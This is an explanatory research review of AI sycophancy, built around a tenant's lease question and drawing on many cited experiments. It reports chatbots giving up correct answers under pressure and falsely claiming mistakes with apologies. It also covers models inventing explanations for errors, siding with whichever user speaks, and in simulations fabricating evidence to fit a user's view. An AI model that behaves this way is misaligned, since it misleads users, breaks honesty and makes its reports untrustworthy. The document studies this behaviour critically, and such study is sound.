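Those dropped answers were hard to count. When told that the user's friends disagreed, models sometimes replied that they didn't have friends, and the AI judge recorded this as an abandoned answer. A second pass found that between 50% and 99% of the apparent abandonments in each model were such deflections. Flips are also easy to miscount. *Sycophancy* tests that search a reply for the correct word will pass "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" when Mars was correct, because the reply contains "Mars". Aamir and Bin Adil (2026),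 in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, estimated that such word-matching had hidden 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation in the two models they tested.

That earlier paper also reported that distress was much more effective than plain doubt against the smallest Llama model. The result disappeared in the larger study, which varied the wording, so it probably depended on the particular sentence used. Differences between model families held up better. Plain doubt was more effective than distress against most of the Qwen models, but less effective against the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who trains a model to withstand one kind of pressure therefore can't assume that it will withstand another.

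### Refusing to withdraw an error

Failing to take back a wrong answer gets less attention. A chatbot that tells the tenant 30 days, and repeats it after being told that the lease specifies 60, has done at least as much harm as one that concedes too easily.

How models treat their wrong answers is also harder to measure, because a test needs many wrong answers. The study by Alnasser and colleagues has few on factual questions, so it provides little evidence. The trivia experiment is more useful. Between 67% and 96% of the models' wrong answers did not become right after a challenge. This range doesn't show how often models kept the same wrong answer, since it includes cases where they switched to another wrong answer or gave up. A small model may also never have learned the right answer, so failing to produce it shouldn't count against the model.

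The arithmetic tasks avoid that last problem, because the model can always recalculate the answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with texts they had written. Some contained only a final value and a verdict. Others added a full round-by-round calculation, which was either correct or had an error planted in one round.

A correct calculation protected a right answer. Challenges and opinions made the model give it up only 4 to 6 percentage points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text contained just the value and verdict. But a faulty calculation also protected a wrong answer. Compared with a wrong value on its own, it reduced the effect of a user's challenge by 29 points in one condition and 41 in another.

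The model could still distinguish faulty calculations from correct ones to a useful degree. It corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of its replies to the two challenges, and gave up the correct one in only 6% and 4%. This part of the experiment used only 21 problems. On fresh problems, the protection for correct calculations was no longer clear, and Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern when presented with an opposing opinion. These results are too limited and inconsistent to show that explanations generally make models less likely to change their answers.

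The mechanism is still plausible. A chatbot generates each reply from the transcript of the conversation, so if it has written three paragraphs on why the lease requires 30 days' notice, those paragraphs could lead it to repeat that answer when the tenant asks "Are you sure?" The tenant may do better to paste clause 14 into a new conversation and ask what notice it requires, because the earlier explanation won't be there.

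The same system can hold on to wrong answers and give up right ones. On the arithmetic tasks, Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than incorrect ones when a user offered a different opinion. Alnasser and colleagues cite research by Kumaran and colleagues that may help explain this combination, which found that models were overconfident in their first answers and also overreacted to contradiction. Training a chatbot simply to hold firm would reduce its sycophantic concessions but leave more of its errors in place, and training it to yield would correct more errors but increase those concessions. Sonnet 4.6 got better results by redoing the sum.

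## How does a concession made to please mislead differently from an honest one?

When a chatbot tells a tenant "You're right, I was wrong" about a lease, the tenant has a reason to doubt its earlier answer. That reason is weaker the more often the chatbot says this about correct answers. If it concedes to every objection, the tenant can't learn from the concession whether the earlier answer about the lease was right.

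### What a concession is worth as evidence

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about leases, gets 90 right, and then faces an objection to every answer. It concedes 8 of its 10 errors (80%), but also retracts 27 of its 90 correct answers (30%). It has written "I was wrong" 35 times, and was wrong in only 8 of those cases, or 23%. If it retracted just 2% of its correct answers, 82% of its concessions would be accurate.

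| Out of 100 challenged answers | Gives up 30% of right answers | Gives up 2% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers conceded | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers conceded | 27 | 1.8 |
| Share of concessions that withdraw a real error | 23% | 82% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results:

odds of an error after a concession = odds before it × (share of errors conceded ÷ share of right answers conceded)

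Before the concession, the odds that the answer was wrong are 1:9. The concession multiplies those odds by the rate at which the chatbot concedes when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it concedes when it is right. That ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, if the chatbot concedes to please, and 0.8/0.02, or 40, if it concedes honestly. The chatbot admits its real errors equally often in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often it retracts correct answers.

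A more accurate chatbot has to be even stricter about not giving up correct answers. If it is right 99% of the time and still gives up 2% of its correct answers, only 29% of its concessions withdraw a real error, because it has so few errors to concede.

These rates are invented, but 30% is plausible. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their correct judgments when a user asserted something false. OpenAI's o3 reversed 18%. At that rate, about a third of the chatbot's concessions would retract a real error.

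The calculation also assumes that users object to right and wrong answers equally often. If they mostly challenge answers that look odd, more of the challenged answers will be wrong. If half of them are wrong, then even for the chatbot that gives up 30% of its right answers, the original answer would have been wrong in 73% of the cases where it concedes. This doesn't apply to a tenant who objects because they want to leave on 1 June, not because the answer looks odd.

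Most published tests don't report both rates the formula needs. The trivia experiments by Aamir and Bin Adil come close, but they counted how often wrong answers became right, which leaves out cases where a model admits it was wrong and then gives another wrong answer.

A concession can be very good evidence of an error when a model makes it despite instructions to defend its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told language models to argue for an assigned answer to a reasoning puzzle, whether or not it was correct. The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. A concession was therefore more than 100 times as likely when the answer was false.

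Nearly half of these concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The models had to argue that it would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5, when the answer is day 9. Anyone who works through the puzzle can see that this position is wrong, which gave the models a reason to abandon it. In 14 of the 119 concessions, the model corrected a person who had already agreed with it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please. The exact ratio shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbots, though, because the instruction to persuade discouraged concessions of every kind. GPT-5, which the researchers used in the last of their four experiments, never conceded in 702 conversations.

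The tenant usually has no way to learn a chatbot's rates. In another of the experiments, people had four conversations with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. The adviser then argued against a correct answer they felt sure of. People who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the always-right adviser 67% of the time and to the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. A tenant who learns about the notice period from a landlord weeks later gets very little of this feedback.

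### What a false concession does

The most obvious harm is that the tenant loses a true answer. The chatbot had read the clause correctly, but the letter now goes out with the wrong date, 1 June. An honest chatbot can cause the same harm if it rechecks the clause and misreads it, so this harm isn't unique to concessions made to please.

A sycophantic concession also makes the tenant's own belief look like independent confirmation. Suppose the notice period must be either 30 or 60 days, and the tenant starts out 60% sure of 30. The chatbot, which is right nine times in ten, correctly says 60. The tenant's belief in 30 should fall to 14%. The tenant then objects, and the chatbot concedes. If the tenant assumes that the chatbot gives up only 2% of its right answers, belief in 30 should jump to 87%. The tenant is now much surer of the wrong figure than before asking, although the only thing added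 since the chatbot's answer is the tenant's own objection. A tenant who knew that the chatbot gives up 30% of its right answers would be only 31% sure of 30 after the concession.

Some AI systems support whichever side is speaking. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties of blame in 25% of the pairs. Instructions to put agreement first raised this to 63%. Someone who hears only one of those verdicts may mistake it for an independent opinion.

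The statement "I made a mistake" can also be false. ScienceBlog's *ChatGPT often won't defend its answers* describes an older test in which ChatGPT gave up a correct answer with the words "You are correct! I apologize for my mistake," though it had made no mistake until then. The tenant who reads such a message is misled about the lease and also comes to believe, wrongly, that the chatbot misreads notice clauses. If the chatbot adds that it confused two clauses, it is describing something that never happened. A developer who treated such apologies as error reports would look for the fault in how the system reads leases, when the fault is in how it handles objections.

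The last harm comes later, when the chatbot retracts a real error. A tenant who has seen it concede too easily has good reason to doubt this retraction too. By the figures above, when such a chatbot says "I was wrong", it has made a real error 23% of the time, and the tenant can't tell from the wording whether this is one of those times. An honest retraction stands out only if it includes something the false ones lack, such as the clause.

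### When the pressured concession is right

A chatbot that concedes for no good reason can still end up with the right answer by luck, and then its "I was wrong" is true.

This concession is still one of the 35 in the example, and it reads exactly like the 27 that withdraw a correct answer, so the tenant has no reason to trust it more than those. If the chatbot writes "I've looked again, and you're right" without having looked, that sentence is false even though the new date is correct. The tenant has also gained less than it seems, because the chatbot has only repeated the date they gave it. A real check would have given the tenant the same date and a clause to show the landlord.

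The tenant could test the concession by objecting to the new answer too. If the chatbot moves to 60 after one unsupported objection and back to 30 after the next, it is following the objections. If it stays at 60, it might have checked, or it might just be less likely to yield the second time, so the tenant should still ask for the clause.

### Why careful reasoning doesn't protect the user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly logical person can be misled if they take the AI system for an impartial source.

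Their imaginary user has seen some evidence, d₀, and considers several hypotheses, each with a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one of these, h*, with a chance equal to that probability, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot replies with an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws its example, d₁, from the world as it would be if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

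p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths then average the result over every hypothesis the user might have stated and every example the chatbot might have given in reply. The average is p(h | d₀), the user's initial belief, so the conversations bring users no closer to the truth on average.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. If 100 people each think rule A has a 70% chance of being right and rule B a 30% chance, about 70 of them will tell the chatbot A and about 30 will tell it B. The chatbot then gives each person example after example that fits what they said. In the end, about 70 are nearly certain of A and about 30 are nearly certain of B, whichever rule is true. A sycophantic concession seems to be an extreme case of this, because the chatbot takes its answer directly from the user's objection.

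Warning people helps only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of users who begin undecided between a true opinion and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one of the opinions and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one of two real pieces at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the false opinion.

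Hardly any did so with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the number significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. In the lease example, it might say that many landlords accept 30 days, which could be true and still leave the tenant with the wrong figure.

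Chandra and colleagues then had their simulated users fully understand how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not know how often this one was sycophantic. These users adopted the false opinion much less often, but chatbots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of their replies still misled them significantly more often than an impartial one did. At higher rates, the users noticed the sycophancy and discounted whatever the chatbot told them. On average they stayed close to undecided, which kept them from adopting the false opinion but also from learning the true one. The simulation contains no retractions, but it shows how honest messages lose their value once a user has learned to distrust the speaker.

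### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an AI agent built on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

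The researchers gave the agent different instructions for different groups. For someone who had guessed "goes up by two", the confirming agent might show 8, 10, 12, while the disconfirming agent might show 2, 8, 14. A third agent used a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default agent had no instructions on which sequences to choose.

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
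|---|---|---|
| At random, from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who played with the default agent. They also became far less confident, which was appropriate because most of them still hadn't found it. People who played with the default agent found it least often but became slightly more confident. The researchers told a fifth agent to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of the people who played with it found the rule.

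The comparison between the random and default agents is the firmest result. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming agents could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, which may have affected its average. The game is abstract and has no real consequences, unlike a tenant's move out of their home. The default agent's behavior may also have been an attempt to help, since showing a matching example is a natural response to someone who states a guess.

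Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a more personal belief, whether people think they behaved well in a quarrel. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

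People who received the endorsing replies thought themselves more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

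Telling people the reply came from an AI system rather than a human didn't change its effect on these judgments. Endorsement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser objective, which fits the idea that a concession does harm because people mistake it for independent confirmation. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. So the percentages measure the gap between endorsement and disapproval, and some of that gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

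Neither of these studies tests a false retraction. The agent in the number game selected examples, and the models in the quarrels took the user's side, but none of them stated a fact and then took it back.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that opened with a balanced overview, then either stayed balanced or moved to the user's view. When the chatbot complimented users, it seemed less authentic if it moved to their view (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, it seemed more authentic if it moved (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). A plain "It's 30 days, I misread it" might therefore arouse less suspicion than a gushing apology. The differences are small, though, and the chatbot had no true claim to withdraw.

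Users also can't be relied on to notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that sycophantic help reinforced novices' misconceptions when they tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs, and that most of them said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy. Jones and colleagues did record real concessions. Among people who had disagreed with the model, 8% ended up accepting its original position after it conceded, compared with 71% when it didn't. But in nearly all those concessions, the model was withdrawing a false claim. The people who got it to concede may also have been the ones who understood the puzzle best and would have held out anyway.

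In a direct test, a chatbot would give a correct answer and participants would object to it. The chatbot would then, at random, keep the answer, switch without comment, or switch and say it had made a mistake. Researchers could separate the harms that these studies combine by comparing what people believed a week later and how they responded to a genuine retraction afterwards.

### Which answer lingers?

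Research on misinformation usually deals with false claims that keep influencing people after they are retracted, whereas a false concession retracts a true claim. If the usual pattern holds, the "60 days" the tenant read should still influence them somewhat. That would reduce the harm if it made them hesitate before posting the letter, as it might, or remember in June that the chatbot had first given a different figure.

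This is an inference that none of the experiments above tested, and there are reasons to expect little protection. A retracted claim loses more influence when people have another answer to replace it, and the tenant already had one. The tenant's understanding of the move also depends on 30 rather than 60, because they used 30 to work out the leaving date, write the letter and perhaps book the van. Forgetting won't help either, because the chatbot's first answer corrected the tenant's mistake, and someone who forgets both the correction and its withdrawal still has the original mistaken belief.

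The tenant should be more likely to keep believing the true answer if they had no figure in mind and only asked "Are you sure?" When the chatbot then drops its answer without giving another, the tenant has only "60 days" to fall back on. If this reasoning is right, a chatbot does more lasting damage by switching to the user's own figure than by abandoning its answer.

### When deferring to the user is honest

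A chatbot shouldn't treat every unsupported objection as pressure, because the tenant may know things that it can't. How far it should defer depends on why the tenant says "it's 30". Suppose again that the answer is either 30 or 60, and that on the chatbot's reading there is a 90% chance it is 60. If the tenant is reading from a paper copy and would get the figure wrong only one time in 20, the objection multiplies the odds on 30 by 19 and raises its probability from 10% to 68%. If the tenant badly wants to leave in June, and would say 30 nine times in ten if it were true and six times in ten if it weren't, the objection raises the probability only to 14%. The two messages may be identical, so the chatbot's best response is often to ask, "Are you reading that from the lease?"

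A model that always defers concedes without considering whether the user is right. Naveed and Fain used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell one version of a model to back down and assume that the user had context it lacked. They told another version to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. After repeated challenges from a user who favoured a wrong or alternative answer, this firmer version was right on 81.9% of questions, and their most sycophantic version on 8.7%. The two did about equally well on a general knowledge test with no user pressure, so they differed far more in how they handled objections than in what they knew. But no user in the test with challenges had better information than the model, so it can't show how often the firmer version would wrongly refuse to defer.

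To defer honestly, a chatbot has to keep the user's evidence separate from its own. If the tenant mentions a signed amendment that isn't in the upload, it could write:

"Clause 14 of the lease you uploaded requires 60 days' notice. I haven't seen the amendment, but if it's valid and cuts the period to 30 days, your 1 June date works. Before you send the letter, I'd check that your landlord signed the amendment."

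In this reply, the chatbot accepts what the tenant may know without falsely confirming it. It attributes the 30 days to the amendment, so the tenant has no reason to treat its answer as independent evidence for that figure. It doesn't apologise for a misreading, because it didn't misread anything. If the amendment later turns out to be void, the tenant will know that the 60 days still applies.

The tenant's word should settle some questions. If the chatbot assumed they moved in during May and they say it was March, it should use March and say its assumption was wrong. The tenant also decides what to send. They may want to ask the landlord to accept 1 June even though the lease requires 60 days, and the chatbot can help write that request without agreeing that the lease requires 30.

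## What does admitting an error do to users' trust?

When a chatbot tells a tenant that it misread the notice clause in their lease, the tenant learns the correct notice period and also learns that the chatbot can misread leases. They may then rely on it less, even when it is right. Newspapers have long faced the same problem when they print corrections.

### The corrections dilemma

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed. In one post, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The post was based on a real story that the CBC and the New York Times had both retracted. Participants rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC, then saw a second feed and rated both again. The second feed contained the CBC's retraction,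 a post in which a critic asked why anyone had published such an unreliable source, both posts, or neither.

The table compares each group with the people who saw neither post. Both scales run from 1 to 4.

| Second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

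The retraction cut the share of people who thought the claim somewhat or very accurate from 63% to 19%. It improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust in the publisher by 0.12. Freitag and colleagues still call this a dilemma, because readers benefit while the publisher loses trust. Admitting the error before the critic spoke did not detectably improve trust in the CBC.

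Trust in the CBC fell least when it kept quiet and only the critic spoke, perhaps because 53% of the people in that group still believed the story. They had little reason to trust the CBC less for an error they didn't think it had made.

Some loss of trust may be deserved, since a false story is evidence about the accuracy of an outlet's other stories. Whether a loss of 0.11 points was too much or too little depends on how accurate the CBC usually is. The experiment also used only one story, from an outlet that many Americans don't know well, and measured trust immediately afterwards.

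Corrections may work partly by reducing trust in the original source. *Mechanisms in continued influence* (Westbrook, Wegener and Susmann, 2023) reports three studies in which people's view of the original source changed when a new source labelled its claim false. That view was related to how far they still believed the claim, and discrediting the original source reduced belief further. A chatbot that retracts its own claim can't rely on this effect as much, because the tenant has to trust the same chatbot about the 60 days.

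Trust may fall further when it was higher to begin with. Freitag and colleagues found the largest falls among people who trusted the media most. *The differential consequences of correcting misinformation for high and low credibility sources* (Dobbs, Butler and Swire-Thompson, 2026) found that a correction reduced doctors' credibility more than politicians' in one experiment, but reduced both equally in a second. Credibility fell most for sources who had been wrong on purpose.

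### A chatbot that corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) studied a case closer to the lease. The study recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. While discussing health, Drew stated a common myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief in it. After more small talk, a third read a correction on a webpage, a third got one from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third got one from Drew. They then rated their belief in the myth again and judged Drew's trustworthiness and expertise, all on seven-point scales.

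| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that all three methods worked equally well, but that only self-correction did so without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't support the second conclusion, because every participant encountered an error and a correction, and nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the correction. Drew's 5.59 could therefore be a fall from 6, a rise from 5 or no change. The ratings do show that participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when somebody else did.

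Even that result is less secure than it looks, because the study was small. The researchers calculated that 120 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the type of correction explained about 9% of the variation in ratings. It explained 7.5% for trustworthiness and 6.6% for expertise. Small studies that detect effects of this size tend to overestimate them. The reported degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis covered only 102 people, and the main text doesn't explain why the other 18 were left out.

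"Equally well" means only that Sen and Lee found no difference in belief. A rough calculation from their averages, with about 33 people per group, suggests that Drew's correction could have lowered belief by anywhere from one point less than Dr. Kerry's to about two-thirds of a point more. A one-point gap would matter on a seven-point scale.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the admission. Drew's correction went through the evidence, asked for the user's reasoning and challenged it, so these participants saw Drew argue competently for the right answer. In the other groups, Dr. Kerry or the webpage supplied the evidence, and Drew never acknowledged the mistake. Participants may have given Drew credit for its honesty or for its knowledge of spinach.

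Participants' comments suggest that people guess at a source's motives when it doesn't admit an error. One person in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". People who heard the correction from Drew more often described a good-faith mistake. If deliberate falsehood damages trust in a source the most, as Dobbs and colleagues found, that is a reason for a chatbot to admit an error before someone else exposes it.

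Admitting the error did not help the CBC, but it apparently helped Drew. The comparisons differ, though, because the CBC's critic only asked questions, whereas the webpage and Dr. Kerry firmly established that Drew was wrong. An admission probably does most for trust when compared with an equally convincing correction from someone else, and least when compared with an error that hardly anyone has noticed.

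Sen and Lee also report that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in that group and near zero in the others. Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport so that later corrections work better. One short conversation is weak evidence for that advice, and they note that a social bond makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's errors. Someone with a practical question, such as a tenant asking about notice periods, also has little use for small talk.

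### Apologies, promises and repairs

Research on robots shows more about what repairs trust. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed by design. It froze, put a triangle in the wrong place, or moved on without having picked up its piece. Sometimes it then carried on as if nothing had happened, and sometimes it apologised vaguely, saying "Something might have gone wrong with me". At other times it named the failure and, if it had misplaced or missed a piece, fixed it.

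People rated the robot higher after either kind of acknowledgement than after none, especially when it had misplaced or missed a piece. Even a vague admission apparently improved their opinion of the robot, although it left them to find and fix the problem. That is tolerable when they can see the misplaced triangle on the table, but the tenant can't see that the chatbot has misread a clause. Telling them "the notice period may not be accurate" could improve their opinion of the chatbot without helping them find the error.

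People's preferences among apologies are also an uncertain guide to their trust. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies, each followed by the same successful fix. The apologies were rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), empathic (dwelling on regret and the harm done) or explanatory (saying how the mistake came about). People generally preferred explanations, though they favoured empathy after a gender-biased suggestion and had no clear preference after an invented citation. The study measured which reply people liked, not what they believed or relied on. In the warehouse fire experiments, explaining how an error arose had no detectable effect on how much readers used the false claim.

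Studies conflict on whether a machine preserves more trust by taking the blame. Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which accepting responsibility preserved trust better than shifting it, and another study that found this only for human-like agents, not machine-like ones. In a robot navigation experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), blaming outside factors worked best. A chatbot should choose between "I misread the clause" and "the scan was blurred" by which is true, even if the other would repair more trust.

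Verbal attempts to repair trust also become less effective as errors repeat. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore people's trust to its original level when their robot kept failing. Promises are particularly risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

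Showing improvement seems to work better. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which showing people that an AI system had improved raised their trust above where it started. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which a robot that fixed its own mistake without asking regained more trust than one that waited for approval. The closest a chatbot can come to this during a conversation is to reread the lease and show the clause. This shows that it can get this answer right, but the underlying model hasn't improved.

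### Can a graceful admission make people trust too much?

If admitting an error raises users' trust in a system without making it more accurate, they could accept more of its wrong answers. There are signs that trust can rise in this way. Sen and Lee cite a study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that had made none. One of Drew's users wrote that seeing it correct a mistake made them more confident in it and more willing to believe what it said. Another thought that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Drew had learned nothing, because the researchers had planned both the myth and its correction.

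Some extra trust can be justified, however, because a system that retracts an error has shown that it sometimes catches its mistakes. How much extra trust is justified depends on how many it catches. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and neither ever retracts a right answer.

| | Catches 5 of its 20 errors | Catches 18 of its 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers left standing | 95 | 82 |
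| Wrong answers among them | 15 (16%) | 2 (2%) |

A tenant who thinks "it would have told me if that was wrong" is nearly right about the second chatbot but badly wrong about the first. They can't tell from one retraction which they are using, because retractions are more likely both from a chatbot that checks well and from one that makes more mistakes. In the tests where small models had to notice their errors unprompted, the best model caught about a quarter of them, the same rate as in the first column. Larger systems may do better, but users shouldn't assume so from a well-phrased apology.

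Users are also poor at noticing the remaining errors for themselves. In two other experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI adviser had four conversations with each student, then argued against an answer the student was unsure of. The table shows how many students switched to the adviser's answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 95% | 61% |
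| Students did not | 90% | 89% |

Students who weren't given the right answers didn't lose trust in the adviser after four wrong arguments in a row. They did say that the always-wrong adviser made more mistakes than the always-right one, by a point on a seven-point scale, but this didn't change what they did. Trust started high and fell only when people learned of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved reliable.

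How plausible an answer sounds can't replace that information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people won't generally agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some thought the answers were reliable because they "sounded reasonable".

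This weakens the case for keeping quiet about errors to stop people trusting too much. A retraction is one of the few ways a tenant learns that an answer was wrong, so withholding it would leave them like the students who never saw the right answers. The objection applies much more strongly to choosing a retraction's wording by how much trust it wins. A designer who did that would favour vague apologies and promises, since both can improve ratings without making the next answer better.

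Sen and Lee asked people how far they would trust Drew in future but didn't test whether they accepted its next claim. In a fairer test, participants would get ten more answers after the retraction, some of them wrong, and researchers would count how many right and wrong answers they accepted. If self-correction made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the higher trust rating would be a warning sign.

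### What to say about similar questions

After a retraction, the user has to decide which other answers to doubt. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how well it will answer another. These judgements were predictable, but often wrong about where the models would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because it failed on ones they expected it to get right.

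A retraction can correct these guesses by naming the other answers that might share the problem. In the lease example, the chatbot would name the other figures it took from the same document, because it may have misread those too. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would give the tenant no more reason to doubt the rent review date than the capital of France. The chatbot should use what it can see in the conversation to decide which answers to name, such as which ones came from the same pages.

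It could write:

"I was wrong about the 30 days. Clause 14 requires 60. I've also checked the two other figures I gave you from this lease. Clause 9 does give 14 days for returning the deposit. I can't confirm the rent review date because page 6 is missing from your file, so you'll need to check it on the paper copy."

The tenant can now rely on the deposit figure and knows to check the review date. If both had been wrong, the chatbot should have said that it had misread three figures in this lease and that the tenant shouldn't rely on any others without seeing the clause.

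A system can also be easier to use when people know the pattern of its errors. In the puzzle experiment, a robot that repeated one kind of failure lost less trust than one that failed in different ways. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe logistics workers whose trust in an imperfect planning system grew as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. If a chatbot tends to miss schedules at the back of a lease, telling the tenant so would also help with the next lease.

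The chatbot usually can't discover such a pattern from one conversation, but its developer can by testing it on many leases. The developer could then give the chatbot a measured figure to pass on, such as "in tests, I got the notice period wrong in 4 leases out of 100". Without a measured figure, the chatbot shouldn't make up a percentage. Nor should it promise to be more careful next time, because the same model will probably read the next lease.

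## How far should a retraction reach once the error has been used?

Each place the wrong notice period has reached needs its own correction. By the time the chatbot corrects the figure, the tenant has used the 30 days to work out a leaving date, put that date in a letter and told a flatmate. The chatbot may also have saved the figure to its memory or added the move to a calendar, and other tenants with the same standard lease may have received the same wrong answer.

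| Where the error went | Who can still correct it | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving date of 1 June | The chatbot | Work out the date again and state it |
| Letter, still a draft | The chatbot or the tenant | Change the date and tell the tenant |
| Letter, already sent | The tenant | Draft a follow-up to the landlord |
| Flatmate | The tenant | Offer a one-line message to forward |
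| Calendar entry | The chatbot if it has access, otherwise the tenant | Move the entry, or ask the tenant to |
| Saved memory | The chatbot or the tenant | Replace the notice period and the leaving date |
| Other tenants | The company | Nothing, unless it can report the error to the company |

The chatbot can't see most of this, so it should ask, "Have you sent the letter or told anyone the date?" The answer may change the correction. Suppose the error is discovered on 20 May and the tenant never sent the letter. Sixty days from then is 19 July, so a chatbot that just replaced 1 June with 1 July would make a second mistake. If the letter did go out on 2 May, the landlord might accept it as notice for 1 July or might insist on a new one, and the chatbot should say that it doesn't know which.

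### Does the model keep using the old figure?

A retracted figure usually stays in the conversation, which the model processes again before each reply. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the latest value of something when its earlier values are still in the context. In the hardest test, models processed logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and answered a question about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Both got all 40 right when given the final state directly, so their errors came from tracking the changes.

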